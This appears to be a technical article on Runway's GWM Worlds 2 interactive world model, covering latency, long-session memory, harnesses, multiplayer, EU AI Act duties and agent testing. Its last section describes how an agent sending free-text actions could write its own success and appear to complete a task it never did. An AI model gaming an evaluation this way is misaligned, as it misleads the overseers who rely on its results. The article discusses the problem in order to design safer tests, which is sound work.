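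A short queue of finished frames can hide an occasional delay. Suppose a step normally takes 38 ms, one step takes 100 ms, and two finished frames are waiting. During the slow step, playback uses 2.4 frames while the model adds one, so the queue shrinks by 1.4 frames and the player notices nothing. Each normal step then gains 3.7 ms, so the queue returns to its original length after 16 of them. Without the queue, the previous frame would have stayed on screen for an extra 58 ms, and 2,800 samples of sound would have been missing.

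However, the queue makes the controls slower to respond. Two waiting frames add 83 ms to both totals in the table, because a new input can't change frames the model has already made. Characters has a similar problem when a user interrupts it, and Amplify Partners describes how Runway then clears the waiting sound. A world model could discard its waiting frames when the player presses a key, but it would also have to remove them from the KV cache. Otherwise, later frames would build on events the player never saw.

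A queue of finished frames can't help for long if the model is too slow on average. At 45 ms per frame, a queue of two would run out after 25 frames, or about a second. A video game can catch up by skipping a late frame and calculating where everything should be in the next one. GWM Worlds 2 can't, because the model has to generate frame 61 before frame 62 even if the software never shows frame 61.

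The player would then see either stutters or slight slow motion, with a one-second sword stroke taking 1.08 seconds. Slowing the sound to match would lower every voice by more than a semitone unless the software corrected the pitch. A world designed for 24 frames per second would take 1.4 seconds to show each second of action if it ran at 17, the speed of Microsoft's model. Microsoft's model avoids this because Stevenson and colleagues trained it on gameplay sampled at ten frames per second, so it generates frames faster than playback requires.

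A poor connection can cause the same frozen picture, but the two faults look different once the picture moves again. When the model is late, the world stops and then continues from the same point, whereas during a network failure the server may keep generating, so the character is several steps further on when the picture returns.

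## Keeping the world consistent over a long session

Even if every frame arrives on time, the picture can get worse over a long session, or a place can change while the player is somewhere else. Runway says that sessions have no preset length, but this only means that the model can keep producing frames, not that the picture and the places will stay stable.

Runway acknowledges that real-time generation still trades fidelity for speed, and that very quick camera rotations can degrade details, textures and geometry. Training a model on its own output reduces drift, but a model that keeps every frame sharp may still generate a different kitchen each time the player walks in. Runway says only that long-term memory is imperfect. It says the first GWM Worlds kept space consistent over long sequences of movement, but this is an easier test than keeping a place the same when the player returns to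 it.

### A player returns to a broken vase

Suppose a session starts in a sitting room. The first frame shows a small table with a blue vase, next to a door to the garden. The genesis prompt includes the table, the vase and a bookcase on the opposite wall, behind the camera. The player turns to look at the bookcase, where the model has added a brass clock that wasn't in the prompt. At 20 seconds, the player heads for the garden and knocks over the vase, which breaks on the floor. The door shuts at 24 seconds, and the player comes back at 80.

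The last view of the room is frame 576. With the 48-frame window assumed earlier, the model can use that frame up to frame 624, two seconds later. When the player opens the door again at frame 1,920, the cache has held only garden frames for 54 seconds. The text action that broke the vase is gone too, because text tokens leave the cache along with their frame.

The model still has the first frame and the genesis prompt. Runway shows no test like this one, but the attention pattern suggests the following results:

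| Detail | What the model still has | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Table, door and wallpaper | The first frame | Close to the original, at least from a similar angle |
| Vase | The first frame and the prompt, both with the vase intact | Whole again |
| Shards on the floor | Nothing | Missing |
| Bookcase | One phrase in the prompt | A bookcase, but with different books |
| Brass clock | Nothing | Missing or replaced |

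As with the greenhouse door, the lasting context does more harm than good for the vase, because it describes a state that has ended. The player's view makes this worse, because a player who enters through the door shown in the first frame faces the opposite wall, which that frame doesn't show.

The model also has to recognize that this is the same room. If Runway's camera numbers are changes from one frame to the next, the cache doesn't add them up into a position. The model would then depend on a text action such as "walks back into the sitting room", or on the outside of the house resembling earlier frames.

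Some information about the room may survive in the cached garden frames. The model computed the stored keys and values of each frame while it could still attend to the frames before it, so they can carry traces of those frames. With $L$ attention layers and a window of $W$ frames, information can pass back through at most

$$R = L \times W$$

frames in this way. With 40 layers (another assumption) and 48 frames, that would be 1,920 frames, or 80 seconds, which is long enough to reach the broken vase. But $R$ is an upper limit. The information has to pass through many garden frames, and a model keeps it only if training has rewarded it for doing so. Anything that stays visible has a much better chance. If the player carries a shard into the garden, each new frame can copy it from the one before.

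### Finding old frames by camera position

One remedy is to store old frames outside the window and bring back those that show the place the player is about to see. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a real-time model that does this by giving every frame a pose, meaning the position and orientation of the camera. To generate a new frame, the model retrieves stored frames with nearby poses and uses them as context. If the player returned to the sitting room, the model would retrieve old frames of it, however long the player had been away.

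This saves a lot of computation. World Labs estimates that generating 4K video at 60 frames per second in the ordinary way takes over 100,000 tokens per second, so keeping an hour of it in context would take well over 100 million tokens. RTFM runs at interactive speed on a single H100 processor because the number of frames it retrieves doesn't have to grow as the session gets longer.

World Labs writes that the world "will never be forgotten", but gives no benchmark scores to support this. Storing a frame forever doesn't guarantee that the system retrieves it or that the model reproduces it accurately. World Labs also lists moving worlds and interaction with them as future extensions. If a vase broke, frames from before and after would have almost the same camera pose, so pose alone couldn't determine which to use.

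Nearby frames can also show the wrong things. A frame of the sitting room and a view of the garden wall may have cameras a metre apart, pointing the same way, with a brick wall between the two scenes. Fang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *AgiWorld*, describe a system that checks which surfaces the new camera could see. It generates video in five-second chunks. After each one, a separate network estimates the distance to every visible surface, and the system adds these surfaces to a cloud of 3D points, each linked to the frame it came from. For a new camera position $o$, a stored point $x$ counts as visible if it passes two tests:

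$$\text{visible}(x) = \big[\,n_x \cdot (o - x) > 0\,\big]\;\big[\,z(x) \le (1+\delta)\,d(x)\,\big]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. In the first, $n_x$ is the direction the surface faces, so the back of a cupboard doesn't count when the camera is in front of it. In the second, $z(x)$ is the point's depth from the new camera, $d(x)$ is the depth of the nearest surface along the same line of sight, and $\delta$ is a tolerance of 0.05. If the garden wall is 3 metres away and the table is 1 metre behind it, the table fails the second condition because its depth, 4 metres, is more than 1.05 × 3 = 3.15 metres.

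The system then picks the frame whose visible points cover the most of the upcoming view. It next picks the frame that covers the most of what is left, and so on, up to five frames. The generator gets these frames and a map that links parts of the new picture to the matching parts of the old ones.

Fang and colleagues tested the model on 60-second camera paths that circle a real scene and return to the start. They used FID, a statistical distance between generated and real frames (lower is better). AgiWorld's model scored 21.7, and the best of seven other models, Lyra 2.0, scored 25.5. Removing the visibility test and a related rule for maintaining the memory raised the AgiWorld model's score only slightly over the whole minute, to 22.3, but raised it from 51.8 to 57.7 over the last ten seconds, when old frames matter most. FID measures memory only indirectly because it doesn't compare the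 first view of a place with the second.

The maintenance rule is meant to stop drift. If a newer point lies clearly in front of a surface that an earlier frame showed reliably, the system treats the newer point as an error. That makes sense in a world where nothing moves, and Fang and colleagues removed training clips with moving people, vehicles or flowing water. But the rule could fail if the player had moved the vase to an empty chair instead of breaking it. If an earlier frame showed the back of the chair 3 metres away, a vase at 2.7 metres would fall below the limit of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the system would drop it from memory and keep the old vase on the table. If the player breaks the vase, the rule doesn't reject the bare table, because it isn't in front of anything, but it doesn't remove the frames with the intact vase either.

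### Compressing the past into a learned memory

Five retrieved frames may miss something that a sixth would show. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCrafter*, use more frames at about the same cost by training a network to compress them. Their system works as follows:

1. It stores the latents of all past frames with their camera poses.
2. Before each new chunk of 33 frames, it selects the latest latent and eight older ones that together cover as much as possible of the coming views.
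3. An encoder combines the nine latents into one internal representation. The encoder started out as part of a network trained to show a scene from new angles, so it had already learned a good deal about 3D space.
4. A second network takes four camera poses from the coming chunk and extracts what is relevant to them, in the form of 3,840 tokens.
5. The video generator attends to these tokens along with recent frames.

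Yu and colleagues trained the networks jointly with the video generator, so the networks learn how views fit together without any step that calculates the distance to a surface.

Storing the latents is a minor problem. Each has 61,440 numbers, so an hour of video at 16 frames per second would take up about 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. It is harder to choose which latents the generator should use.

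To test memory, Yu and colleagues generated 725 videos per model from 145 starting images, along camera paths of 528 to 1,648 frames that return to places already visited. They compared each first view with the matching later one, using LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look, and PSNR, which measures how closely their pixels match:

| Model | Kind of memory | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
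|---|---|---|---|
| EchoWM | Sliding window | 0.582 | 12.6 dB |
| HY-WorldPlay | Retrieved frames | 0.515 | 13.0 dB |
| Lyra 2.0 | Estimated 3D geometry | 0.487 | 14.1 dB |
| WorldCrafter, modified | Four retrieved latents | 0.497 | 13.9 dB |
| WorldCrafter | Learned | 0.255 | 18.0 dB |
| WorldCrafter-fast | Learned | 0.186 | 20.9 dB |

EchoWM is the closest to GWM Worlds 2 here because it also relies on a sliding window. The clearest evidence for learned memory comes from comparing WorldCrafter with a modified version that has the same training and the same number of memory tokens but passes retrieved latents straight to the generator.

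The scores reflect both forgetting and inaccurate steering. If the camera doesn't return to the same spot, the two views differ even when the model has forgotten nothing. Inaccurate steering can't explain the gap between Lyra 2.0 and WorldCrafter-fast, because Lyra 2.0 followed the camera path more accurately. The fast version's lead over the slow one is harder to interpret, because its frames scored lower for image quality (64.0 against 69.1) and pictures with less fine detail are easier to match.

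Yu and colleagues also measured how much time the memory adds. Their method adds 0.062 seconds per chunk, while estimating depth and projecting old frames into the new view, as systems like Lyra 2.0 do, adds 1.346 seconds. A 33-frame chunk lasts 1.375 seconds at 24 frames per second, so the depth-based method would leave the model almost no time to generate each chunk in real time.

WorldCrafter-fast still falls short of what Runway offers. It generates 16 frames per second on four processors at 640 × 384, about a quarter of the pixels in 720p. The team's browser demo plays at 10 frames per second in chunks of 3.3 seconds, and a new input doesn't take effect until the next chunk.

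WorldCrafter handles movement better than AgiWorld. More than half of the test scenes contained moving subjects, and Yu and colleagues show examples in which a subject leaves the view and comes back looking the same. But they didn't test objects that change permanently. The system selects old latents by how much of the view they cover and uses age only to break ties, so it could easily select eight that show the vase intact. Yu and colleagues also report that the fast model still drifts, which can gradually change how a remembered place looks.

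A memory of past frames also can't show what happened out of sight. If a cat was asleep on the sofa when the player left, the stored frames show a sleeping cat, but a minute later it might still be there or it might have gone to the kitchen. Someone or something has to decide where the cat is and pass that to the model.

### Which of two old frames is still true

For the vase, the obvious solution is to trust the newest frame that shows the table. Some models already do this. *Old Is Not False* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied generators that store each frame with its capture time. Swapping the times of two frames, with nothing else changed, made the models generate the other state, so they evidently treated the frame with the latest time as correct.

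This works for a vase that stays broken, but it can fail when something returns to an earlier state. If the player switches on a lamp in the sitting room, leaves, and switches it off from the hall, the newest frame of the lamp still shows it lit, while an older frame correctly shows it dark.

Wang and colleagues' method, ReDate, dates each frame by when its content is valid instead of when it was captured, using a log of actions. The old frame of the dark lamp would then count as current. Without new training, the share of steps that showed the right state after such reversals rose from 0.36 to 0.62 in a model called FAR, and from 0.003 to 0.19 in HY-WorldPlay. Correct dates solve only part of the problem, since HY-WorldPlay was still wrong about four times out of five.

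GWM Worlds 2 already receives something close to such a log, because its event stream lists every action with its times. But it lacks a store of old frames for the log to refer to. And if the vase broke while the player was outside, there would be no frame of the shards to assign a new date to.

### Storing the world outside the video

In a game engine, a broken vase stays broken because the program records it as broken. *WorldWeave* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to generated video. The system first builds a 3D world, adding terrain in squares of about 256 metres. An AI agent plans where roads, buildings and woods should go, and ordinary software follows the plan to place 3D objects and checks that they stand on the ground and don't collide. Each accepted addition becomes part of a new version of the world and leaves everything already there unchanged.

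To show the world, the software follows a camera path through it and calculates the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel. A video generator, MiniMax-H3, turns these distances and a description of the style into a video. The video never changes the stored world, so errors in the picture can't damage it.

Huang and colleagues compared WorldWeave with ten other systems on 120 tasks of 15 seconds each. In 40% of the tasks, a named object had to disappear from view and return. An AI model graded how well each video preserved the object, from 1 to 5, and a video scored zero if the object never disappeared and returned. WorldWeave averaged 2.30, EchoWM 2.21 and MiniMax-H3 on its own 0.44. More than half of MiniMax-H3's videos must have scored zero to give an average that low, so its score is partly due to a failure to follow the camera instructions.

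WorldWeave's lead over EchoWM in memory score is too small to mean much, because WorldWeave's own average ranged from 0.70 to 1.75 when Huang and colleagues generated five scenes with five different sets of random noise. People saw a bigger difference, rating WorldWeave 4.73 out of 5 for keeping objects consistent, against 3.42 for EchoWM. However, the team had picked the 20 cases they rated with the help of automatic scores and its own viewing. The memory test also covers only 15 seconds, compared with about a minute in the other two papers.

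The stored world preserves shapes but not the appearance of surfaces, so when the player returned, the table would have the same height and position but its wood grain would be generated again. In one of the 25 repeated videos, the sky turned black for a while, although the geometry and the prompt were the same as before. Huang and colleagues list long-term memory for appearance as future work.

Huang and colleagues also list changing worlds as future work, since WorldWeave can add objects but not alter existing ones. In principle, a stored world suits the vase better than a collection of frames, because a program could replace one object with another and every later view would show the change. But it would lose much of the freedom of GWM Worlds 2, where a player can write a text action such as "the room floods". A stored world would need software to work out where the water goes. The system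 would also have to build the world before showing any video, and Huang and colleagues evaluated WorldWeave's consistency but not its speed.

None of these four systems handles sound. If the brass clock had been ticking, a model with any of these memories would still have to generate the tick from scratch.

### What users of GWM Worlds 2 can do

Users can describe a returning view in words. For the sitting room, the text might read: "The table by the door is bare. Blue shards lie on the floor. A brass clock stands on the bookcase." Runway gets better quality from prompts written in advance because they can describe everything that comes into view when the camera turns around. In the live demo, the model has to generate it without a description.

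This should restore the facts but not the look, because the text doesn't describe the shape of the shards or the face of the clock. It also contradicts the first frame and the genesis prompt, which still have the vase on the table. The text has to reach the model before the room comes into view, and players can't type that fast, so either someone has to prepare the sentence and assign it to a key, or a harness has to send it at the right moment.

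Fang and colleagues found that their model tends to generate whatever the prompt names, even when the prompt says it is absent. It also makes small objects too large if the text describes them. If GWM Worlds 2 behaves the same way, "there is no vase on the table" could bring the vase back, so "the table is bare" would be safer.

Another result from *AgiWorld* suggests that text alone can do little to keep a place consistent. The system includes an AI agent that keeps a written plan of the world and describes each coming view in detail. Fang and colleagues kept this agent but replaced the video model with three others, which also received detailed descriptions. With AgiWorld's own model, a journey through a courtyard stayed in the courtyard. With the others, it ended at a purplish stone wall, in blurred vegetation or in an open landscape. This was a single example, and the team had designed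 the agent around its own model.

A picture would preserve more than a description. Users can't add a picture during a session, but they could save a frame that shows the shards and start a new session from it, with the vase removed from the genesis prompt. The lasting context would then include the broken vase, but it would include the garden only if the new prompt described it. The player would also notice the restart. An opening video could show both the room and the garden, but nothing in Runway's description suggests that the video's frames stay in the cache longer than others.

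## Running a session: playing, directing and sharing

A session in Runway's demo starts from a preset, which contains a first frame, a genesis prompt and a list of actions, each bound to a key or mouse button. The user can type a short idea, such as "third person perspective dirt bike in a snowy landscape", and a language model assistant generates the first frame, drafts the genesis prompt and binds actions to keys. Runway says this takes seconds, and the user can edit everything before pressing play.

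A preset for the dirt bike might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Draft | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| First frame | A rider in a red jacket, seen from behind on a forest track | The bike faces the way the player will want to ride |
| Scene | Pines, packed snow, low sun, wind | The text matches the picture |
| Subject | The rider, with a red jacket, a white helmet and a low voice | The colours match the picture |
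| Laws | Gravity works as on Earth, and the camera follows the rider | The laws allow every action on the keys |
| Keys | W: "The rider accelerates". Space: "The rider jumps the bike" | The wording makes sense anywhere in the world |

A mismatch between the picture and the text matters more than it would in a short clip, because the model attends to both for every frame. If the text gave the rider a blue jacket and the picture showed a different one, the contradiction would last the whole session.

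The text each key sends also needs careful wording. If the W key sent "The rider accelerates along the track", pressing it in an open field might make a track appear. Runway's examples, "The character moves forward" and "The character throws a ball", are general enough to work almost anywhere.

Key presses also raise a timing problem. Every text action has an end time, but when a player presses W, nobody knows when they will let go. For riding, the software can keep the action going until the player releases the key. A throw needs a set length, because a quick tap lasts only two or three frames and the arm might otherwise stop halfway. Runway doesn't say how its demo sets these times.

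### Starting from a video

A session can also continue from an existing video, which gives the model information about motion and sound that a still image lacks. For example, a picture of the bike in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, or what its engine sounds like.

Runway demonstrates this with an eight-second battlefield clip it had generated. When the clip ends, the player takes over, runs forward, fires a rifle and dives to the ground while machine guns and a mortar go off around them. Runway says the surroundings and sound stay consistent with the clip.

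Runway calls the method prefilling because frames from the video fill the place of frames the model would have generated. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that also starts this way. The system encodes a short clip of real gameplay, loads it into the KV cache and shows it to the player before the model starts generating. The cache holds 20 latents, or two seconds, so anything earlier in the clip has dropped out by then.

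If GWM Worlds 2 also had a two-second window, only the last quarter of the battlefield clip would still be in the cache when play began, so a creator who wanted a face or voice to carry over would do better to put it near the end of the clip. Runway doesn't say whether users also have to describe the clip in a genesis prompt.

### Three ways to supply actions

Users can write all the actions before generation starts, choose one whenever the model pauses, or send them while the world keeps running.

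| | In advance | Turn by turn | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare an action | Unlimited | As long as the player will wait | Tens of milliseconds |
| What a player can change | Nothing after the start | The next stretch of the story | Anything with an action ready, at any moment |
| Quality | Better than live, according to Runway | Not reported | Lower at present |
| Uses that Runway suggests | Films, advertising | Visual novels, interactive films | Games, interactive experiences |

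Runway attributes the better quality to the text, which can describe much more of the scene when it is written in advance. Suppose the rider brakes after six seconds and the camera swings round. A writer who has planned this can add "a frozen lake comes into view, with a wooden jetty and two parked snowmobiles". In live play, pressing the key sends only "The rider brakes". That sentence can't mention the lake because the player might brake anywhere.

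Typing the longer description during play would take too long. At 40 words a minute, even "The rider brakes and turns round" takes nine seconds to type, and a rider moving at 10 metres per second would travel 90 metres in that time. Runway says that even vision-language models, which can write the description from the picture, can't react within tens of milliseconds. If one took a second, its description would be 24 frames out of date.

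Turn-by-turn play avoids this by pausing the world. When the player picks "Head for the lake", a language model has time to turn that into a full set of timed actions. These should be closer in quality to actions written in advance, though Runway reports no comparison. During the pause, the sounds of the wind and the engine either stop or need a loop to fill the gap.

A developer could also prepare several descriptions for one key and have software switch between them. Near the lake, the brake key would then send the description that mentions the jetty. But the software would have to track the rider's location, which is one of the things a harness does.

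### When a player talks to a character

Runway's example of a task that needs a harness is dialogue with a non-player character, meaning one that no person controls. Suppose the rider stops at a mountain hut and the player asks the keeper, "Is the pass open?" As Runway describes it, GWM Worlds 2 takes in text actions and camera movement during play, but not the player's voice. The harness would have to do roughly the following:

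1. Detect that the player has finished speaking, transcribe the question and work out that it is for the keeper.
2. Look up what has happened so far, such as whether an avalanche has blocked the pass.
3. Write the keeper's answer.
4. Send the answer as a text action addressed to the keeper, with suitable start and end times. At 150 words a minute, ten words take four seconds, or 96 frames. A much shorter slot might rush the line or cut it off.
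5. Record anything that matters later, such as a promise to lend the rider a key.

The answer takes time to prepare. In Runway Characters, the voice agent alone needs about 1.2 seconds. To fill the delay, the harness could immediately send a prewritten action such as "The keeper looks up and thinks". Having the rider on screen speak the question too would require another text action, and the player would hear the rider repeat what the player had just said.

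The harness's record can also differ from what the video shows. The harness might send "The keeper hands over the key" and record that the rider has it, while the model generates video of the keeper waving. To catch this, the harness would need another model to check the video, which takes more time.

Runway has published more about this arrangement for Solaris, its model for generating software interfaces. Alaluf and colleagues separate reasoning from rendering. A language model tracks the session, interprets what the user wants, decides whether to change the current scene or move to a new one, and writes prompts for the world model, which generates the picture. In one example, the same drag across a picture of a hand either zooms in on the wrist or measures the hand, depending on the behaviour the system has set.

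The language model is slow, but it doesn't need to respond to every mouse movement. Its prompt can define in advance what a drag means in the current scene, and the world model can then respond quickly to each drag, which it receives as input for the next frame. Key bindings in GWM Worlds 2 work similarly, but the model has no input for clicks on objects. If a player clicked on one of two cups, a harness would have to describe the action in words, such as "the rider picks up the cup on the left".

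Alaluf and colleagues compared Solaris with interfaces that Claude Opus 5 had coded. Across nearly 7,500 judgments from 250 people, participants thought Solaris followed the instruction better in 62% of comparisons and the coded version did in 25%. This supports the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the language model contributes, because the comparison didn't include a version of Solaris without it.

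The researchers also warn that a convincing wrong answer is worse than none when people are learning or shopping. A hut keeper in a game can safely invent the weather, but the harness for a generated museum guide would need to take facts, such as a painting's date, from a checked source.

### Several people in one world

In Runway's demo, each participant picks a role with its own actions. Players each have a character, and the director changes the scene. In one clip, a player crosses a desert as a survivor with a spear while a director makes a campfire flare up and turns the sunset into a starry night. All participants receive the same video and sound.

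Several people can share a session without a special multiplayer model because GWM Worlds 2 already accepts overlapping text actions for different subjects, whether they come from one person or several. The main restriction is that all players see the same picture. If two players walk in opposite directions, the camera can follow only one, and the other loses sight of their character. Runway doesn't say who controls the camera in a shared session.

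A shared stream can also put players with slower connections at a disadvantage. If a player's connection adds 100 milliseconds in each direction, they see an attack 100 milliseconds late and their parry takes another 100 milliseconds to reach the server, so they lose almost five frames in total.

*MIRA* gives every player a separate view. Hu and colleagues built it for Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, and trained it on 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches between bots. The model predicts all four views together:

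$$p_\theta\big(z^{1:P}_{t+1} \mid z^{1:P}_{\le t},\, a^{1:P}_{\le t}\big)$$

Here $P$ is the number of players (four), $z^{1:P}_t$ is the set of latents for all their views at step $t$, and $a^{1:P}_t$ is the set of keys they are pressing. The system stacks the four latents into one tall grid, and tokens in each view can attend to tokens in the others. This helps the model put the ball in the same place from every angle. In one generated collision, the player who caused it sees a "DEMOLITION" message, an explosion fills the view of the player who was hit, and a third player sees smoke in the distance.

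| | GWM Worlds 2 demo | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| World | Anything a user can describe | Three Rocket League arenas |
| Picture | One, shared by everyone | One for each of four players |
| Controls | Text actions and camera movement | Nine keys per player |
| Director | Yes | No |
| Speed | 24 frames per second, hardware not disclosed | 20 frames per second on one B200 processor |

Hu and colleagues note that, with several players, a model can attribute a change to the wrong player, ignore one player's key presses or mix up the effects of two players' actions. MIRA always receives the players' key presses in the same order as their views, which helps it learn who controls which car. During training, MIRA's developers also hid some players' key presses at random, so the model learned to drive those cars itself and can take over for anyone who isn't playing. Runway doesn't report what a character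 in GWM Worlds 2 does when its player leaves.

Separate views would require much more computation than a shared picture in GWM Worlds 2. With the token numbers assumed earlier, one shared picture needs about 649 million comparisons per attention layer for each frame. Four views with full attention between them would need 10.2 billion, almost 16 times as many. MIRA makes far fewer comparisons because, when a token draws on earlier frames, it attends only to the same position in the picture. Adding a player to Runway's shared picture requires only a few more text tokens.

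### Why fast camera turns fail

Runway doesn't explain why very quick rotations degrade the picture. One likely reason is how much of the picture the model has to invent at once. If the camera turns at $\omega$ degrees per second and the view is $F$ degrees wide, the share of each frame that is new is roughly

$$\text{new share} \approx \frac{\omega}{24\,F}$$

For a view 90 degrees wide, this gives:

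| Turning speed | Turn per frame | New share of each frame | Frames until the old view is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° per second | 1.25° | 1.4% | 72 |
| 180° per second | 7.5° | 8.3% | 12 |
| 720° per second | 30° | 33% | 3 |

In a slow turn, the model adds a narrow strip to the existing picture, so it can continue a half-visible tree trunk or the line of a roof. At 720 degrees per second, a third of every frame is new, and each tree is on screen for only about three frames. If the model groups four frames into one latent, each latent would have to cover 120 degrees of turning, which is wider than the whole view.

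The image may stay smeared after the camera stops turning. A half-turn at that speed takes six frames, and the model has only the last few as a record of the new view. If those are smeared, the frames generated from them may be too. Training data may add to the problem, since developers often remove clips with sudden turns, as EchoWM's team did.

An operator could limit the turning speed. At 180 degrees per second, a half-turn takes one second. That would feel slow to someone used to shooting games, but it leaves the model much less new imagery to generate in each frame.

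### Opening a world to the public

Runway's announcement describes no safeguards for GWM Worlds 2, though the company may have some. Anyone who opened such a world to the public would have to decide what users may type, whose faces and voices they may use, and how to tell them that the result is artificial.

Inputs are easiest to filter when they aren't live. An operator can check key bindings and uploaded videos before a session starts, and turn-by-turn play leaves time to check each choice. Live free text has to be checked before it reaches the model, which adds delay. The operator also has to check the output, because much of what the model generates isn't specified in the input. If a filter needs 100 milliseconds per frame, the operator can either delay the whole stream by that long or let two or three unwanted frames through before stopping it. In a shared world, everyone sees what the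 director types, so the rules have to suit the youngest person present.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added to the EU's AI Act a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems where such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The regulation's examples of measures include prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection. A fantasy setting doesn't exempt a system, because the test is whether the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds real.

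Impersonation is a particular risk with uploaded video. Runway showed that sound stays consistent when play continues from a clip. If this also holds for a recording of a real person, a user could make that person say new lines in something close to their own voice. An operator could require proof of consent, or accept only clips that its own service generated. Operators also need a rule for free text, since a user can name a celebrity in a genesis prompt.

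The AI Act's labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026, including to American companies that offer their systems in the EU. Providers must mark generated video and sound so that software can detect them as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. A service based on GWM Worlds 2, which Runway announced in September, wouldn't have qualified for the extra time. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2 December.

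Live worlds may be exempt from marking. According to the Commission, people must consume the content immediately, with nobody recording, storing or passing it on. Marking must also be technically infeasible, and users must know that the content is artificial, for instance from a notice at the start of the session. If the operator added a button for saving clips, the saved video would therefore need a mark.

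People must also know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Commission's guidelines treat it as obvious in a single-player game where no other human could take part and all users can tell that the characters are artificial. It is much less obvious in a world with several roles, where the hut keeper could be another player or a harness. Realistic human avatars and voices in immersive environments generally require a notice. Anyone who joins a shared session halfway through needs to get the notice too.

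Deepfakes need a label that people can see or hear without special software. The Commission says a deepfake can show an invented person, if that person could plausibly exist and the audience might take the result for real. Invented forests and castles in a video game don't count. In an evidently fictional work, the label can be discreet enough not to spoil the experience. The labelling duty applies to those who use AI professionally, not to a player who makes a fake of a neighbour for fun, so the operator's own checks matter more in that case.

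Breaches of the transparency duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Operators can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed as adequate for this purpose, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

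## Using generated worlds to test and train agents

The player in a generated world doesn't have to be a person. An AI agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions to carry out an instruction, can send the same text actions and camera movements. Runway presents this as a way to evaluate agents and to train them in varied surroundings. A test runs as a loop:

1. The agent receives the latest frames and an instruction, such as "go to the red flag".
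2. It chooses an action.
3. The world model generates the frames that follow from that action.
4. The agent receives these frames and chooses again, until it finishes the task or runs out of time.

A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the agent succeeded. Researchers call the part of an agent that turns observations into actions its policy, $\pi$. If $o_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$, $\ell$ the instruction and $M$ the world model, the loop is

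$$a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim M(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

In a test on a real robot, the physical world takes the place of $M$. This is slow because people have to watch the robot and put everything back after each attempt. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an evaluation that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. A generated world doesn't have to be reset by hand, and nothing breaks when the agent makes a mistake. But the agent acts on whatever the model generates. If a grip would have failed in reality but the generated frame shows the cup in the robot's hand, the policy carries on, and the rest of the test covers a situation that would never have arisen.

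### Runway's agents and the flag test

In one of Runway's demonstrations, an agent controls both an adventurer and the castle around him. It makes the adventurer move, leap, slash and take a parry stance, and it changes the castle by sending a gust of wind, putting out the torches and making masonry crumble. In another session, an agent rides a jet ski. Runway doesn't name the agent or say how often it received frames. An agent built on a vision-language model would be too slow to react to every frame, so it would have to choose actions that last for many frames.

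Controlling both sides is useful for directing a scene, but it would spoil most tests. For example, an agent told to cross a dark hall could relight the torches.

Runway also gave an agent goals in a generated world containing a humanoid robot, a red flag on the left and a blue flag on the right. The robot could move only forward, backward, left and right. When told to go to the red flag, the agent succeeded on its first try, and it did the same for the blue flag. It also succeeded when told to go to the red flag and then the blue one. In the run whose timeline Runway shows, the agent needed only two actions, strafing left and then moving forward.

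Three successes say little about how reliable the agent is. Suppose the three runs were independent trials with the same success rate $p$. The chance of succeeding every time is $p^3$, and the 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that fails almost two times out of three could still produce this result one time in twenty. The agent would need 29 successes in a row to raise the lower bound on its success rate to 90%, and 59 to raise it to 95%. Treating the trials as equal and independent is also generous, because all three runs used the same simple world and the third was a longer task.

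An agent that could walk to flags but ignored the instruction would have a 1/2 chance of picking the right flag in each of the first two runs, and a 1/2 chance of visiting the two flags in the right order in the third. It would pass all three runs with probability 1/8.

The test had no obstacles or moving objects, and Runway doesn't mention a time limit. It was a weak test of memory if both flags were in the first frame, which stays available to the model throughout. Runway doesn't say who judged success or how close the robot had to get.

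The most serious gap is that Runway reports no run in which the robot should have failed. To succeed, the agent must choose the right movements and the world model must show their results correctly, but the test doesn't measure these separately. If the model tends to bring a walking robot to the nearest flag, an agent could choose the wrong movements and still appear to succeed. Runway could check for this with a control run, sending the robot right and backward to confirm that it doesn't end up at the red flag.

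### When an agent can write its own success

An agent that acts by writing free text could appear to complete a task without carrying it out. It could write "the robot reaches the red flag", and the model might show exactly that. Key presses and motor commands mostly avoid this problem. This is an inference from the design of the input format, and Runway doesn't discuss the problem or report a case of it.

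How much an action gives away depends on its wording:

| Text action | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "The robot reaches the red flag" | Nothing |
| "The robot walks towards the red flag" | When to stop |
| "The robot moves left" | Where the flag is, how to get there and when to stop |

A fixed set of actions limits the problem. Runway used one in the flag test, where none of the four movements mentioned a flag, so the agent had to pick a route. Whoever writes the set still has to leave the result of each action open, for example by writing "The character throws a ball" rather than "The character throws the ball through the hoop". The scene's actions need the same care, because an agent that can send "a red flag stands beside the robot" doesn't have to move.

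Asking agents to describe only attempts, such as "the robot tries to lift the carton", would be a weaker safeguard. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, the prompt said that a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but the video generator Wan2.2 showed the robot lifting it cleanly. The paper attributes this to training videos in which most attempts succeed.

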